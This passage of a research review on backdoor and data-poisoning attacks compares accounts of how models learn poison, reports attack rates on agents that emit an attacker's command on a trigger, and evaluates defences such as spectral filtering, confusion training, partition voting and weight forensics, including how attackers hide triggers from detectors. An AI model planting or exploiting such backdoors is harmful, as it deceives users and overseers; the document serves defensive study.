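| Rare string, average single attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

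Larger models were more vulnerable to the same share of poisoned data. Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor, and its first stage, fine-tuning, made the backdoor more visible. With the file-path trigger, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter models succeeded at least once on 30.2% of prompts after pretraining and on 92.0% after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that a newly pretrained model hasn't yet learned the format in which users talk to the agent.

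These results are for poisoned documents that describe the association between trigger and command in ordinary prose. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent worked far less well. With the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts in the largest models. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned response pattern more easily than a learned "fact". They didn't test this explanation directly, but spikes around the training documents are hard to reconcile with the result, because the imitation conversations looked more like the test prompts than the prose did.

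The file-path trigger also worked on paths that the models had never seen. In the 4-billion-parameter models after fine-tuning, it worked on 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poisoned documents. If the models had memorized each path separately, the trigger should have worked clearly more often on the familiar paths.

On a test set of ordinary terminal tasks, none of the post-trained models wrote the attacker's command. When the string was removed from the tasks in the rare-string experiment or replaced with a harmless identifier, they wrote the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Models pretrained without poison never wrote it, with or without a trigger. General ability did not drop either. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model.

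That last comparison is no help in choosing between the three accounts, because a 0.1% share of poisoned examples would lower accuracy by only about a tenth of a point even if they did as much harm as random wrong labels. The transfer to new file paths is much better evidence that the models had learned a rule.

### Why 250 documents were not enough for the agents

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison. The table shows their results with the rare string, again as the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts after all post-training. Each row is a single run:

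| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poison share | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
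| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |

In the largest model, cutting the poison to a tenth reduced its effect to a twenty-fifth. With the file-path trigger, 250 documents failed at all three model sizes, so that number is not enough for every attack. Souly and colleagues found that the required count hardly grows with the amount of clean text, but the count can still be much higher for a harder task. Their models only had to produce noise, whereas the models here had to reproduce an exact command, in a format the poison never showed, after a great deal of clean post-training. The documents here were also much shorter, at about 200 tokens each.

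These runs also don't show that the share is what matters. In the 4-billion-parameter runs, the count and the share fell together, so either could explain the drop. The three runs with 50,000 poisoned documents had success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, which follow neither the poison share nor the model size. The backdoor worked more often in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with 50,000 poisoned documents in 40 billion tokens, than in any of three similar models with 500,000 in 100 billion, which averaged 4.0%. More poison, by both count and share, gave a weaker backdoor, but one side of this comparison is a single run, so chance is the simplest explanation. A proper test would keep the number of poisoned documents and the model size fixed, vary the amount of clean text, and repeat each run several times.

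*SilentCall* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, comes closer to that design. It reports 161 runs that trained a 4-billion-parameter model to make hidden tool calls, with the numbers of poisoned and clean examples varied separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% attack success, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed, and the training loss did not predict it. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, but the results are still strong evidence that attack success does not simply depend on the poisoned share of the data. They also show that the threshold can be ten times higher than the 50 to 90 examples that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages.

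Earlier evidence that attacks need a constant number of poisoned examples, whatever the size of the training set, is weaker than it looks. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) describes attacks on models that learn to match images with captions. With 300 poisoned examples, attack success was about the same whether the training set had 50,000 examples or 3 million, but the poisoned share never went below 0.01%. With 75, success stayed high up to 1 million examples (a share of 0.0075%) but fell at 2 million (0.00375%) and 3 million. A minimum share between 0.00375% and 0.0075% would explain all of these results as well as a minimum count does.

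### When clean data makes a backdoor learnable

In all these experiments, clean data either weakened the backdoor or made little difference to it. *Homeopathic Learning* reports that clean data can strengthen one. In its German experiment, a student model trained only on 5,000 of the teacher's number lists for Michael never answered in German. With 100,000 lists for other users added, it answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and none of the other users'.

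Longer training doesn't explain the change, because the student still gave no German answers after just as many updates on Michael's lists alone. More poison didn't have the same effect either. With 100,000 of Michael's lists and no clean data, the student answered in German at most 4% of the time. It also didn't need to see any list twice, since it answered 84% of Michael's questions in German after a single pass over 50,000 of his lists and a million others.

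An experiment on MNIST digits makes the cause clearer. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with no patch. A network could fit this data without using the patch, by learning that the shapes of 0 to 4 now mean "7". After training, it classified only 9.8% of new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7" when they had the patch. The researchers then added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, so shape alone no longer predicted the label. The figure rose to 60.5%, while the network classified at most 0.3% of images without the patch as "7". When they instead added 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the figure fell from 9.8% to 6.2%.

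The effect also appeared with more worrying behaviour. The researchers trained a model on answers that gamed a scoring rule, under a system prompt that asked it to do whatever passed the grader. After training on 970 such examples, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt. When 776 of the examples were replaced with normal answers under an ordinary prompt, leaving 194, the rate under the grader prompt rose to 15.7% after the same number of updates.

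In the German experiment, attack success rose from zero to 72% as the poison share fell from 100% to less than 5%, which simple dilution can't explain. Spikes don't explain it either, because the test questions, such as a request for a short story, looked nothing like lists of numbers, and extra clean lists could only have narrowed any spikes around Michael's lists. The rule account explains the result better, but only if we add that the model must be able to learn from the training data which feature the rule depends on. The clean data also had to be similar to the poison. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, German answers fell to zero.

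*Homeopathic Learning* offers a small ridge regression as an explanation. It has one feature for the task (continuing a list) and one for the trigger (the name). Let b₁ and b₂ be the amounts that the task and the trigger contribute to the prediction for a poisoned example, whose correct value is 1. For clean examples the correct value is 0. With m poisoned and n clean examples, training minimizes

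m(1 − b₁ − b₂)² + (a + qn)b₁² + cb₂².

Here a and c are penalties, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The name is a much weaker feature than the task, so c is much larger than a. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

m(1 − b₁ − b₂) = (a + qn)b₁ = cb₂,

and solving for the effect of the trigger gives

b₂ = 1 / (1 + c/m + c/(a + qn)).

With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, b₂ is 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 0.76, but adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. Even unlimited clean data from the same task would raise b₂ only to 0.77, because its upper limit is 1/(1 + c/m), where m is the number of poisoned examples. With 400 poisoned examples, that limit is 0.21. The student actually needed about 500 of Michael's lists, even with 100,000 clean ones.

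The same formula may explain why clean data made little difference in pretraining. Once there is enough clean data for the model to distinguish the trigger from the text around it, adding more has almost no effect, and only the number of poisoned documents matters. Ordinary web text already contains many documents that begin like the poisoned ones and continue normally.

The regression doesn't explain every result. A different model learned to answer Michael in German without any clean data, given 50,000 or more poisoned lists. With only 500 poisoned lists, too much clean data weakened the attack. The best rates in two runs were both 16% with 50,000 clean lists, but zero and 2% with 200,000. The decline began when a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. Attacks don't always need that many, because Souly and colleagues' attack worked with 250 documents spread over 260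 billion tokens, which left nearly every batch without poison.

### Which theories predict a constant count

In Granziol's formula for clustered poison, the penalty λ determines whether the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the training set. If triggered inputs are practically identical, m poisoned examples among n move the prediction by a fraction m/(nλ + m) of the way to the attacker's label. Suppose 250 poisoned examples move it halfway in the smallest training set Souly and colleagues used. Their largest was 43 times as big. If λ is fixed, nλ also grows 43-fold, and the fraction drops to about 2%. If λ shrinks so that nλ stays the same, the fraction remains one half. If λ is zero, a single example has the full effect, which doesn't fit the failure of 100 documents. The pretraining results look most like the second case, in which the total penalty nλ doesn't grow with the data.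 But a language model isn't a kernel regression, and the formula doesn't explain where such a penalty would come from.

A small poison share need not produce a weak backdoor, although Wang and colleagues conclude from their error bounds that it does. If a model trains on n examples, m of them poisoned, and its error rate on the mixture of clean and poisoned examples is R, then its error rate on the poisoned part is at most R divided by the poison share, or Rn/m. If R falls as 1/n, this limit depends only on m, so a constant number of poisoned examples is enough to keep the same guarantee as n grows. If R falls as 1/√n, the number of poisoned examples has to grow as √n. The attack may work better than the bound guarantees, and in the experiments it evidently did.

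Manoj and Blum's theorem corresponds to the faster rate because it assumes that the model makes no training errors. The number of poisoned examples it requires doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, but grows with the VC dimension. If the VC dimension is proportional to the number of parameters, a 13-billion-parameter model would need about 22 times as many poisoned documents as a 600-million-parameter one, while Souly and colleagues found that 250 were enough for both. The two results are compatible because the theorem only gives a sufficient number of examples. It doesn't explain why larger models don't need more, or suggest that they might be easier to poison, as Hu and colleagues found.

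In the quadratic neuron of Seddik and Seddik, an attack with a fixed trigger needs a fixed share of poison, so the model is a poor fit for a near-constant number of poisoned documents. In the example where a clean model is 93.3% accurate, suppose the trigger is just strong enough for 90% attack success when 1% of the class is poisoned. If clean data grows fourfold and the poison count stays the same, the formula for small shares gives a success rate of 55%. With 22 times as much clean data, it gives 15%, not far above the 6.7% error rate without poison. The linear model gives the same two figures, so feature learning makes no difference here.

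The neuron model could account for a 22-fold drop in the poison's share if larger networks responded 2.2 times as strongly to the same trigger. That wouldn't explain the 600-million-parameter runs, in which 250 documents still worked when clean text grew fourfold and network size stayed the same. The neuron's formulas also assume unlimited data, so they include poison only as a share and could not produce a minimum count under any settings.

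Flynn and colleagues also work with a fixed share of poisoned examples. In their formulas for squared loss, more poison strengthens the model's response to the trigger when the training trigger is weak, but can weaken it when the training trigger is strong. More poison also reduces the weight the model puts on the real signal.

The minimum-norm regression from the rule account fits the pretraining results better, because it allows the number of poisoned documents needed to stay constant as the training set grows, provided clean data never contains the trigger. If clean data also contains the trigger, both the regression and the mixture argument for language models imply that the number must eventually grow. This prediction remains untested, because Souly and colleagues used a trigger that ordinary documents would hardly ever contain, and Hu and colleagues used an ordinary-looking one but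 didn't vary how often it occurred in clean text.

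## What the accounts predict for data filtering and training

Developers can defend against poisoning before training, by removing suspicious examples, or during training, by limiting what the model learns from them. (The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists a third group of defences, which inspect or repair finished models.) The three accounts lead to different predictions about these defences:

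| Defence | Poison fitted in spikes | Share too small to matter | Model learns a second rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove high-loss examples | Catches poison | No prediction | Misses poison after the model learns the rule | Image backdoors often have low loss, so it misses them |
| Look for a shared direction | Fails | Fails at very small shares | Works if the poison forms a distinct group | Found over 80% of the poison in 5 of 11 attacks |
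| Confusion training | Fails | No prediction | Works | Found at least 94% of the poison in all 20 tests |
| Limit capacity | Works, at some cost | No prediction | Works only against weak triggers or little poison | Works at a cost in accuracy, and longer training can undo it |
| Vote among separate models | Works against few examples | Depends on count, not share | Works until most models see enough poison | Strong guarantee on MNIST, weak on CIFAR-10 |
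| Differential privacy | Works against few examples | Depends on count, not share | Weakens as the count grows | No useful guarantee against 250 documents |

The small-share account makes few predictions because it explains why poison does little harm on average but doesn't describe how a model learns it.

### Filtering by loss

An isolated wrong label is hard to fit because the rest of the data supports the correct one. Its loss stays high for much of training, so a developer can find it by looking for high losses. Manoj and Blum describe an earlier defence, iterative trimmed loss minimization, which repeatedly selects the lowest-loss part of the training set and updates the model on that part alone. This method makes sense for random mistakes, which made up nearly all the examples that Sanyal and colleagues' adversarially trained network failed to fit.

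A filter that removes examples with high error can miss poisoned examples that share a trigger. In the regression example with 100 flipped labels, the model corrected its errors on the flipped examples five times as fast when they shared a trigger. Suppose the error on each flipped example starts at 2. By the time the model has halved the error on unrelated flips to 1, it has halved the error on triggered flips five times, to about 0.06. At that point, a filter that removes every example with an error above 0.5 would catch all the unrelated flips and none of the triggered ones.

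In many image attacks, the poisoned images have a lower loss than the clean ones early in training. A filter that removes high-loss images would then discard difficult clean images and keep the poison. Li and colleagues' defence, Anti-Backdoor Learning, therefore treats the images with the lowest early loss as suspected poison and uses them to counteract the backdoor. Qi and colleagues tested it against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, using close to the smallest share of poison at which each attack still worked. The defence brought attack success below 20% for only four.

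The defence failed against all three attacks in which some of the images with the trigger did not have the attacker's label. The trigger predicts the label less reliably in these attacks, so the poisoned images are harder for the network to fit. A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore can't know whether to distrust examples with high loss or low loss.

### Looking for a shared direction

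If a network has learned a rule about a trigger, its internal representations of triggered images should have something in common. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this idea into a filter:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record its representation of every training image.
2. For each label, subtract the average representation and find the direction in which the remaining vectors vary most.
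3. Score each image by the square of its coordinate in that direction, and remove the images with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the developer expects.
4. Train a new network on the rest.

To see why this can work, suppose that a share ε of the images with one label are poisoned, and that the average poisoned representation is a distance Δ from the average clean one. Mixing the two groups adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between them. If this is large compared with the ordinary variance, the direction found in step 2 points towards the poison. Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups are separable in this way if

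Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction.

The filter was tested on CIFAR-10 attacks that needed as few as 250 poisoned images, or 5% of one class. The poisoned networks classified 92% to 93% of clean images correctly, about the same as a clean network, and gave the attacker's label to about 90% of triggered images. After filtering and retraining, the error rate on triggered images was within one percentage point of a clean network's. The filter failed on raw pixels, where ordinary variation between images hid the trigger. It needed a representation in which training had amplified the trigger.

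The condition gets harder to meet as the poison share falls. The two averages have to be about 11σ apart at 5%, about 35σ at 0.5%, and about 1,900σ at the 1.6 parts per million in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest models. The filter may still work when the condition doesn't hold, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to.

The filter also had weaknesses against other attacks that poisoned a larger share of the data. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned images that looked like the target class and had its label. Its experiments put 100 of them among 800 images and specified which class the filter should search. The filter flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes, none of these were poisoned. In Qi and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, the filter found more than 80% of the poisoned images in five of 11 attacks. In three of those five, it also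 discarded between 29% and 48% of the clean images.

Researchers have also applied the method to models of program code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that every attack tested on such models succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% poison. Tran and colleagues' condition is already demanding at that share, requiring about 24σ if all the examples count as one group.

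### When filtering is as hard as robust learning

Manoj and Blum's near-equivalence, mentioned earlier, suggests that training more cleverly can't spare a developer the difficulty of filtering. They call a classifier robust if it labels clean inputs correctly and still does so after someone adds any trigger from a known set.

Suppose a filter keeps nearly all the clean examples and leaves so little poison that a robust classifier can fit what remains. Adversarial training on the remaining data then produces a robust classifier, as long as poison made up no more than a third of the original data. Conversely, a training method that produces a robust classifier despite the poison can be used to filter the data. The classifier labels a triggered dog "dog" while the attacker's label is "parrot", and this disagreement exposes the poisoned example. The proof of this second direction allows at most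 one sixth of the data to be poisoned and needs a training method that tolerates twice the actual share of poison, which is one reason the equivalence between filtering and robust training is only approximate.

Both directions assume that the poisoned labels are wrong, so they don't cover attacks that keep the correct labels. They also require enough clean data and a class of classifiers that stays simple enough to learn when every possible trigger is taken into account. The equivalence is about how much data the two tasks need. It extends to computing time only if the adversarial loss can be minimized efficiently, which is possible for some linear classifiers but perhaps not for other models.

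Manoj and Blum also prove that adversarial training can reveal that a data set contains poison before anyone identifies the poisoned examples. If the known set of possible triggers includes yellow stickers, a robust classifier must label a dog "dog" with or without a sticker. It then can't fit examples that label dogs with stickers "parrot", so its training loss stays above zero. In their trials on MNIST, this loss rose with the share of poisoned examples.

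The known set is the weak point because it is much harder to define for text than for pictures. For pictures, it might contain all changes below a certain size, but for text, someone would have to list the phrases that can be added to a document without changing the right response. One of Hu and colleagues' triggers was a company name in a file path, and the set can't include all names because many names in ordinary text should affect a model's answer.

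### Confusion training

Qi and colleagues gave random labels to some clean images to test a filter called confusion training. The network stops fitting most clean training examples but still fits most poisoned ones, so the filter flags as suspect any example whose given label the network still predicts. The method needs a small set of clean images but no list of triggers.

The method draws new wrong labels at every step, because a network could memorize fixed ones. It never draws an image's true label, which can push the network's accuracy on clean images below chance and so reduces false alarms. It repeats the procedure several times. After each round it sets aside the examples with the highest loss, most of which are clean, so poison makes up a growing share of the data for the next round.

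The tests covered 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 9 on a traffic-sign dataset. Confusion training found between 94% and 100% of the poisoned images in every case and wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of the clean ones. Networks trained on the filtered data gave the attacker's label to fewer than 5% of triggered images.

These results used 2,000 clean images. With only 250, the method flagged up to 21% of the clean CIFAR-10 images, although a network trained on the rest was still more than 91% accurate. The method worked reliably with only two of the four network designs Qi and colleagues tried. The lowest poison share they tested was 0.1%, about 600 times the share in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest models. It is unclear how to adapt the method to pretraining, where the model would have to unlearn ordinary language but retain what follows the trigger.

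### Limiting what the model can fit

Another approach leaves the poison in the data and makes the model too simple to learn it. The regression example with 100 poisoned examples and a trigger of length 20 shows when this can work. With only the hidden ridge penalty of 10,000 from its tail coordinates, the model predicts 0.86 for a clean input from class +1 and −0.63 for the same input with the trigger.

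An additional ridge penalty of 80,000 raises the triggered prediction to zero. The clean prediction drops to 0.44, which still has the right sign, so a classifier could remain accurate while the attack fails. But with a trigger of length 40, no penalty is large enough to stop the attack. A penalty shrinks the weights on both the signal and the trigger, and the longer trigger's contribution stays larger than the signal's at any penalty. The same happens with a trigger of length 20 if the number of poisoned examples is doubled to 200.

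Cinà and colleagues found a similar pattern in real classifiers. For their backdoor learning curves, they trained each classifier to minimize

L(clean) + β L(poisoned) + λ Ω(w),

where L is the loss, Ω(w) is a penalty on the weights, and β rises from 0 to 1. The slope of the loss on new triggered inputs at β = 0 measures how readily the classifier starts to learn the backdoor. A developer can calculate this slope without retraining on the poisoned data, and so compare many settings cheaply, but needs examples of the attack to do it.

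When the trigger was larger or more visible, fewer settings let a classifier stay accurate without learning the backdoor, as in the regression example. Cinà and colleagues also identified the training examples that most influenced a prediction. Many of these examples contained the trigger when the classifier was flexible, but not when it was simple.

They then fine-tuned two neural networks of different sizes on ten classes of photographs, for either 10 or 50 passes:

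| Network | Passes | Clean accuracy, 5% poison | Attack success, 5% poison | Attack success, 15% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 95.9% | 41.6% | 88.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 97.4% | 52.6% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 97.8% | 72.0% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 98.8% | 80.7% | 95.1% |

With 5% poison, training the smaller network for fewer passes halved attack success and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. With 15%, the same change made little difference. The slope did not help choose between these networks because, when β was close to zero, it was above 0.99 for all of them, where 1 means the fastest possible learning.

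Granziol limits capacity differently, by penalizing a model whose loss is sensitive to small changes in the input. Training minimizes

average of L + (κ/2) × average of ‖∇ₓL‖²,

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. A narrow spike is steep, so it should be expensive under this penalty. So should a rule that makes a short trigger change the answer. For a linear model, the penalty is equivalent to ridge regression. For kernel regression, Granziol proves that it reduces the range of patterns the model can fit and increases the training error, so protection has a price.

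The loss of capacity explains the penalty's effect better than a further argument from Granziol does. That argument equates the penalty with a larger ℓ, the distance over which a kernel's similarity fades, and claims that this makes it harder for triggered inputs to count as near-clones of the poisoned examples. But inputs are near-clones when the distance between them is small compared with ℓ, so a larger ℓ makes the condition easier to meet.

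The experiments used a deep image network with 2% poison and randomly cropped and flipped training images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success:

| Penalty κ | 90 passes | 450 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9%, 82.1% | 84.2%, 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2%, 72.0% | 82.3%, 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2%, 6.6% | 79.1%, 70.7% |

After 90 passes, the strongest penalty nearly eliminated the backdoor, but accuracy was 5.7 points lower than with the weakest penalty. Training for five times as long recovered 3.9 of those points, but the backdoor returned. The result was almost the same as with 90 passes and a penalty of 30,000. Granziol says that combining the penalty with altered images makes networks immune to poisoning, but in these runs most of the protection disappeared when the network became more accurate.

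### Voting among separately trained models

The defences described so far may fail against a new kind of attack. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee that holds whatever the poisoned examples look like. The method divides the training set into k non-overlapping parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions for each input by vote. Each example's content determines its part, so adding an example doesn't move any of the others.

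One added or deleted example can affect only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the leading label has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, an attacker therefore has to add or delete at least

(n₁ − n₂)/2

examples to change the outcome. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition.

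The guarantee also covers triggered inputs. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it therefore protects against backdoors if the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

More models allow a larger lead, but each model then has less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi report how many changes the vote is certain to withstand for at least half of the test images:

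| Data | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Digits are so easy to classify that 3,000 poor models can do it well by voting. On CIFAR-10, 250 models were both less accurate and less protected against poisoning than 50, because they disagreed too often for the winning class to have a large lead in votes.

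Levine and Feizi get much better results when the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then share a representation learned from the whole training set without its labels. With 1,000 models, the vote on CIFAR-10 was 89.0% accurate and withstood 392 changed labels. But this version gives no guarantee against an attacker who also adds a trigger to the images.

To guarantee protection against 250 poisoned documents, the vote needs a lead of more than 500, which requires more than 500 models even if they all agree. Splitting the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest models among 501 models would give each about 520 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion.

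*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, no method can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If that is right, voting among models comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each model learns from as few examples as possible.

However, the guarantee assumes that a single poisoned document can compromise a model, while Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100. A few models might therefore be enough in practice. If a developer divided the data among five models, 250 poisoned documents would leave each with about 50. The attack starts to work somewhere between 100 and 250 documents per model, so an attacker who had to spread the poison evenly would need between 500 and 1,250. This estimate comes from only one attack, and some backdoors need fewer examples. The developer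 would also have to run five smaller models and find a way to combine their votes on long passages of text.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy also limits the influence of each document, but a developer can apply it to a single model. A training method is differentially private at level ε (unrelated to the poison share) if adding or removing one document multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1, one poisoned document can raise the probability of a backdoor by at most about 10.5%.

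With 250 documents, the factors multiply:

(e^0.1)^250 = e^25 ≈ 72 billion.

If a model trained on clean data had a one-in-a-billion chance of ending up with the backdoor, the upper bound on that chance for a model trained with 250 poisoned documents would be 72, which is uninformative because probabilities cannot exceed 1. With ten poisoned documents, the bound is more useful, at 2.7 times the clean model's chance. Keeping that factor at 2 for 250 documents would take an ε below 0.003, which requires far more noise in training. Practical methods also allow a small chance that the bound fails, and this allowance grows with the number of documents too.

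Even if the guarantee is useless, the noise might still prevent the model from learning the trigger, but the rule account gives little reason to expect this. Differential privacy is meant to hide individual documents while letting the model learn patterns that many documents share, such as a trigger that appears in 250 of them. The models in Ramesh and colleagues' experiments could still learn facts that recurred several times. Protection against attacks that use one or two documents is more plausible, though VaultGemma's low score on factual questions suggests that it can also reduce a model's factual knowledge.

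### Filtering at pretraining scale

Most of these defenses require training extra models or giving up accuracy, so filtering seems the most feasible at pretraining scale. Souly and colleagues' largest training sets held roughly 155 million documents. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents would discard about 1.5 million. Even if it caught all 250 poisoned documents, only about one in 6,200 discarded documents would be poisoned. That is too few for anyone to confirm the attack by reading the discarded documents, but a developer might accept losing 1% of the data.

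An imperfect filter could be enough. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, so catching 60% of 250 should stop it. But an attacker who expects a filter can plant more. If they planted 2,500, the filter would have to catch 96% to leave only 100.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much poisoned text gets through ordinary filtering when an attacker posts it as comments on other people's web pages. They simulated the posting so that no real site was affected. Of about 182,000 pages in a web archive, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and filters for format, language and quality then kept 5.5% of the pages that contained them. Overall, about 0.13% of attempts would reach the training data, so an attacker would have to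 try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 through. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated posting.

These filters reject most web pages. Pages with ordinary comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than poisoned pages. So the filters make the attack take about 18 times as much work, but they are not much good at recognizing poison.

Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, had no effect on how much poison survived. It compared whole documents, and a comment of about 40 words is usually a small part of an otherwise unique page.

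A developer who records where each document came from could limit how many documents any one source contributes. If an attack needs at least 100 documents, a limit below 100 per source should stop an attacker who controls a single site, but not one who posts on thousands of other people's sites. Using only a few trusted sources would leave too little text. Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training set, while the web archive Common Crawl supplies 97%.

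Rewriting is more promising against some attacks. Developers sometimes have a language model rephrase web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed poison that relied on unnatural strings, including the kind that teaches a model to produce gibberish, but about two thirds of false or biased claims written in ordinary language survived. The rule account would predict this difference, because a model can't learn to respond to a string that no longer appears in its data but can still learn a claim from a paraphrase. Rewriting may therefore do little against Hu and colleagues' most persistent backdoors, which came from documents that described the association in ordinary prose.

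Natural-sounding poison is also hard to find in much smaller data sets. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary mathematics questions and answers, then tried to find them with several anomaly detectors and a language model that judged each example's quality. Most of these filters found none of the poisoned examples, and the best one missed more than half. More generally, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

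A filter that checks each example separately may miss what the poisoned examples have in common. *TraceGuard* (2026) instead compares examples across a whole collection of images and captions. It is based on the idea that poisoned examples should be related in measurable ways because they have to influence training together. It ranks examples by several such relationships and adjusts how many to remove, without knowing in advance what fraction is poisoned. In tests on 19 attack configurations, it suppressed a wide range of attacks and kept much more clean data than some competing defences.

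*TraceGuard* depends on the network that turns images and captions into numbers, and attackers who know the method may be able to evade it. *TraceGuard* also removes examples from datasets that contain no poison. We would expect this if, as Khaddaj and colleagues argue, a trigger can look just like a natural feature, because ordinary images and captions share patterns too.

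## What the accounts predict for finding a backdoor in a finished model

Many people use models that somebody else trained, so they can't filter the training data or change the training method. Ordinary benchmarks are little help in finding a backdoor because, on all three accounts, a backdoored model can score normally on tests that don't contain its trigger. A defender therefore has to look for traces in the model itself, and the accounts predict different ones.

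### Traces in the weights

In the regression example with 10,000 tail coordinates, fitting 100 unrelated flips changes each tail weight by about 0.002, so no weight stands out and there is no trigger to find. If the flips share a trigger of length 20, the weight on the trigger coordinate becomes −0.08, while a typical tail weight changes by only 0.0004. A defender who sorted the weights by size would find the trigger right behind the real signal, which has a weight of 0.1. But size alone wouldn't distinguish the trigger from a natural feature, a problem that Khaddaj and colleagues raised.

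The rule would be harder to see if the attacker spread a trigger of the same length evenly over 10,000 otherwise unused coordinates, because each would get a weight of 0.0008. The backdoor would work just as well, but to see it the defender would have to know which coordinates to combine. The small-share account again makes no prediction.

In at least one kind of backdoored language model, different triggered prompts seem to share a mechanism. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features. Some features detected the trigger, others carried the signal through the network, and others tracked the output language. Removing features that carried the signal could suppress the switch, and activating certain features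 could cause it without the trigger. Isolated spikes seem unlikely to produce features like these.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers without running the suspect model. The backdoor made small language models agree with a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Khilar subtracted the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and measured how strongly the difference acted on each token. This score is useless by itself, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes rank the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore looked for tokens whose scores were unusually high compared with several clean fine-tunes of the same model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token out of roughly 50,000 was part of the trigger.

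The method found a side effect of the backdoor, not the part that makes it work. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the method reads, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. An attacker who controls training can also hide the side effect. In eight models trained with a penalty on Khilar's score, the method never found the trigger, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

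### ToxScreen: about 800 backdoored models

Defenders often have no clean version of a model to compare it with. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested what they can do without one. They fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models from six language models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The backdoors had four aims:

- to make the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse
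- to make it label harmful requests as safe
- to make its answers strongly negative
- to make it negative about one named person whenever that person came up.

The triggers included the single token "pls", a phrase about the year, a set of names for Joe Biden, and a writing style. In most models, 10% of the training examples were poisoned. The training data also contained the same kinds of requests without the trigger, followed by normal answers.

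The defender in this test has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no information about the trigger. The defender also doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

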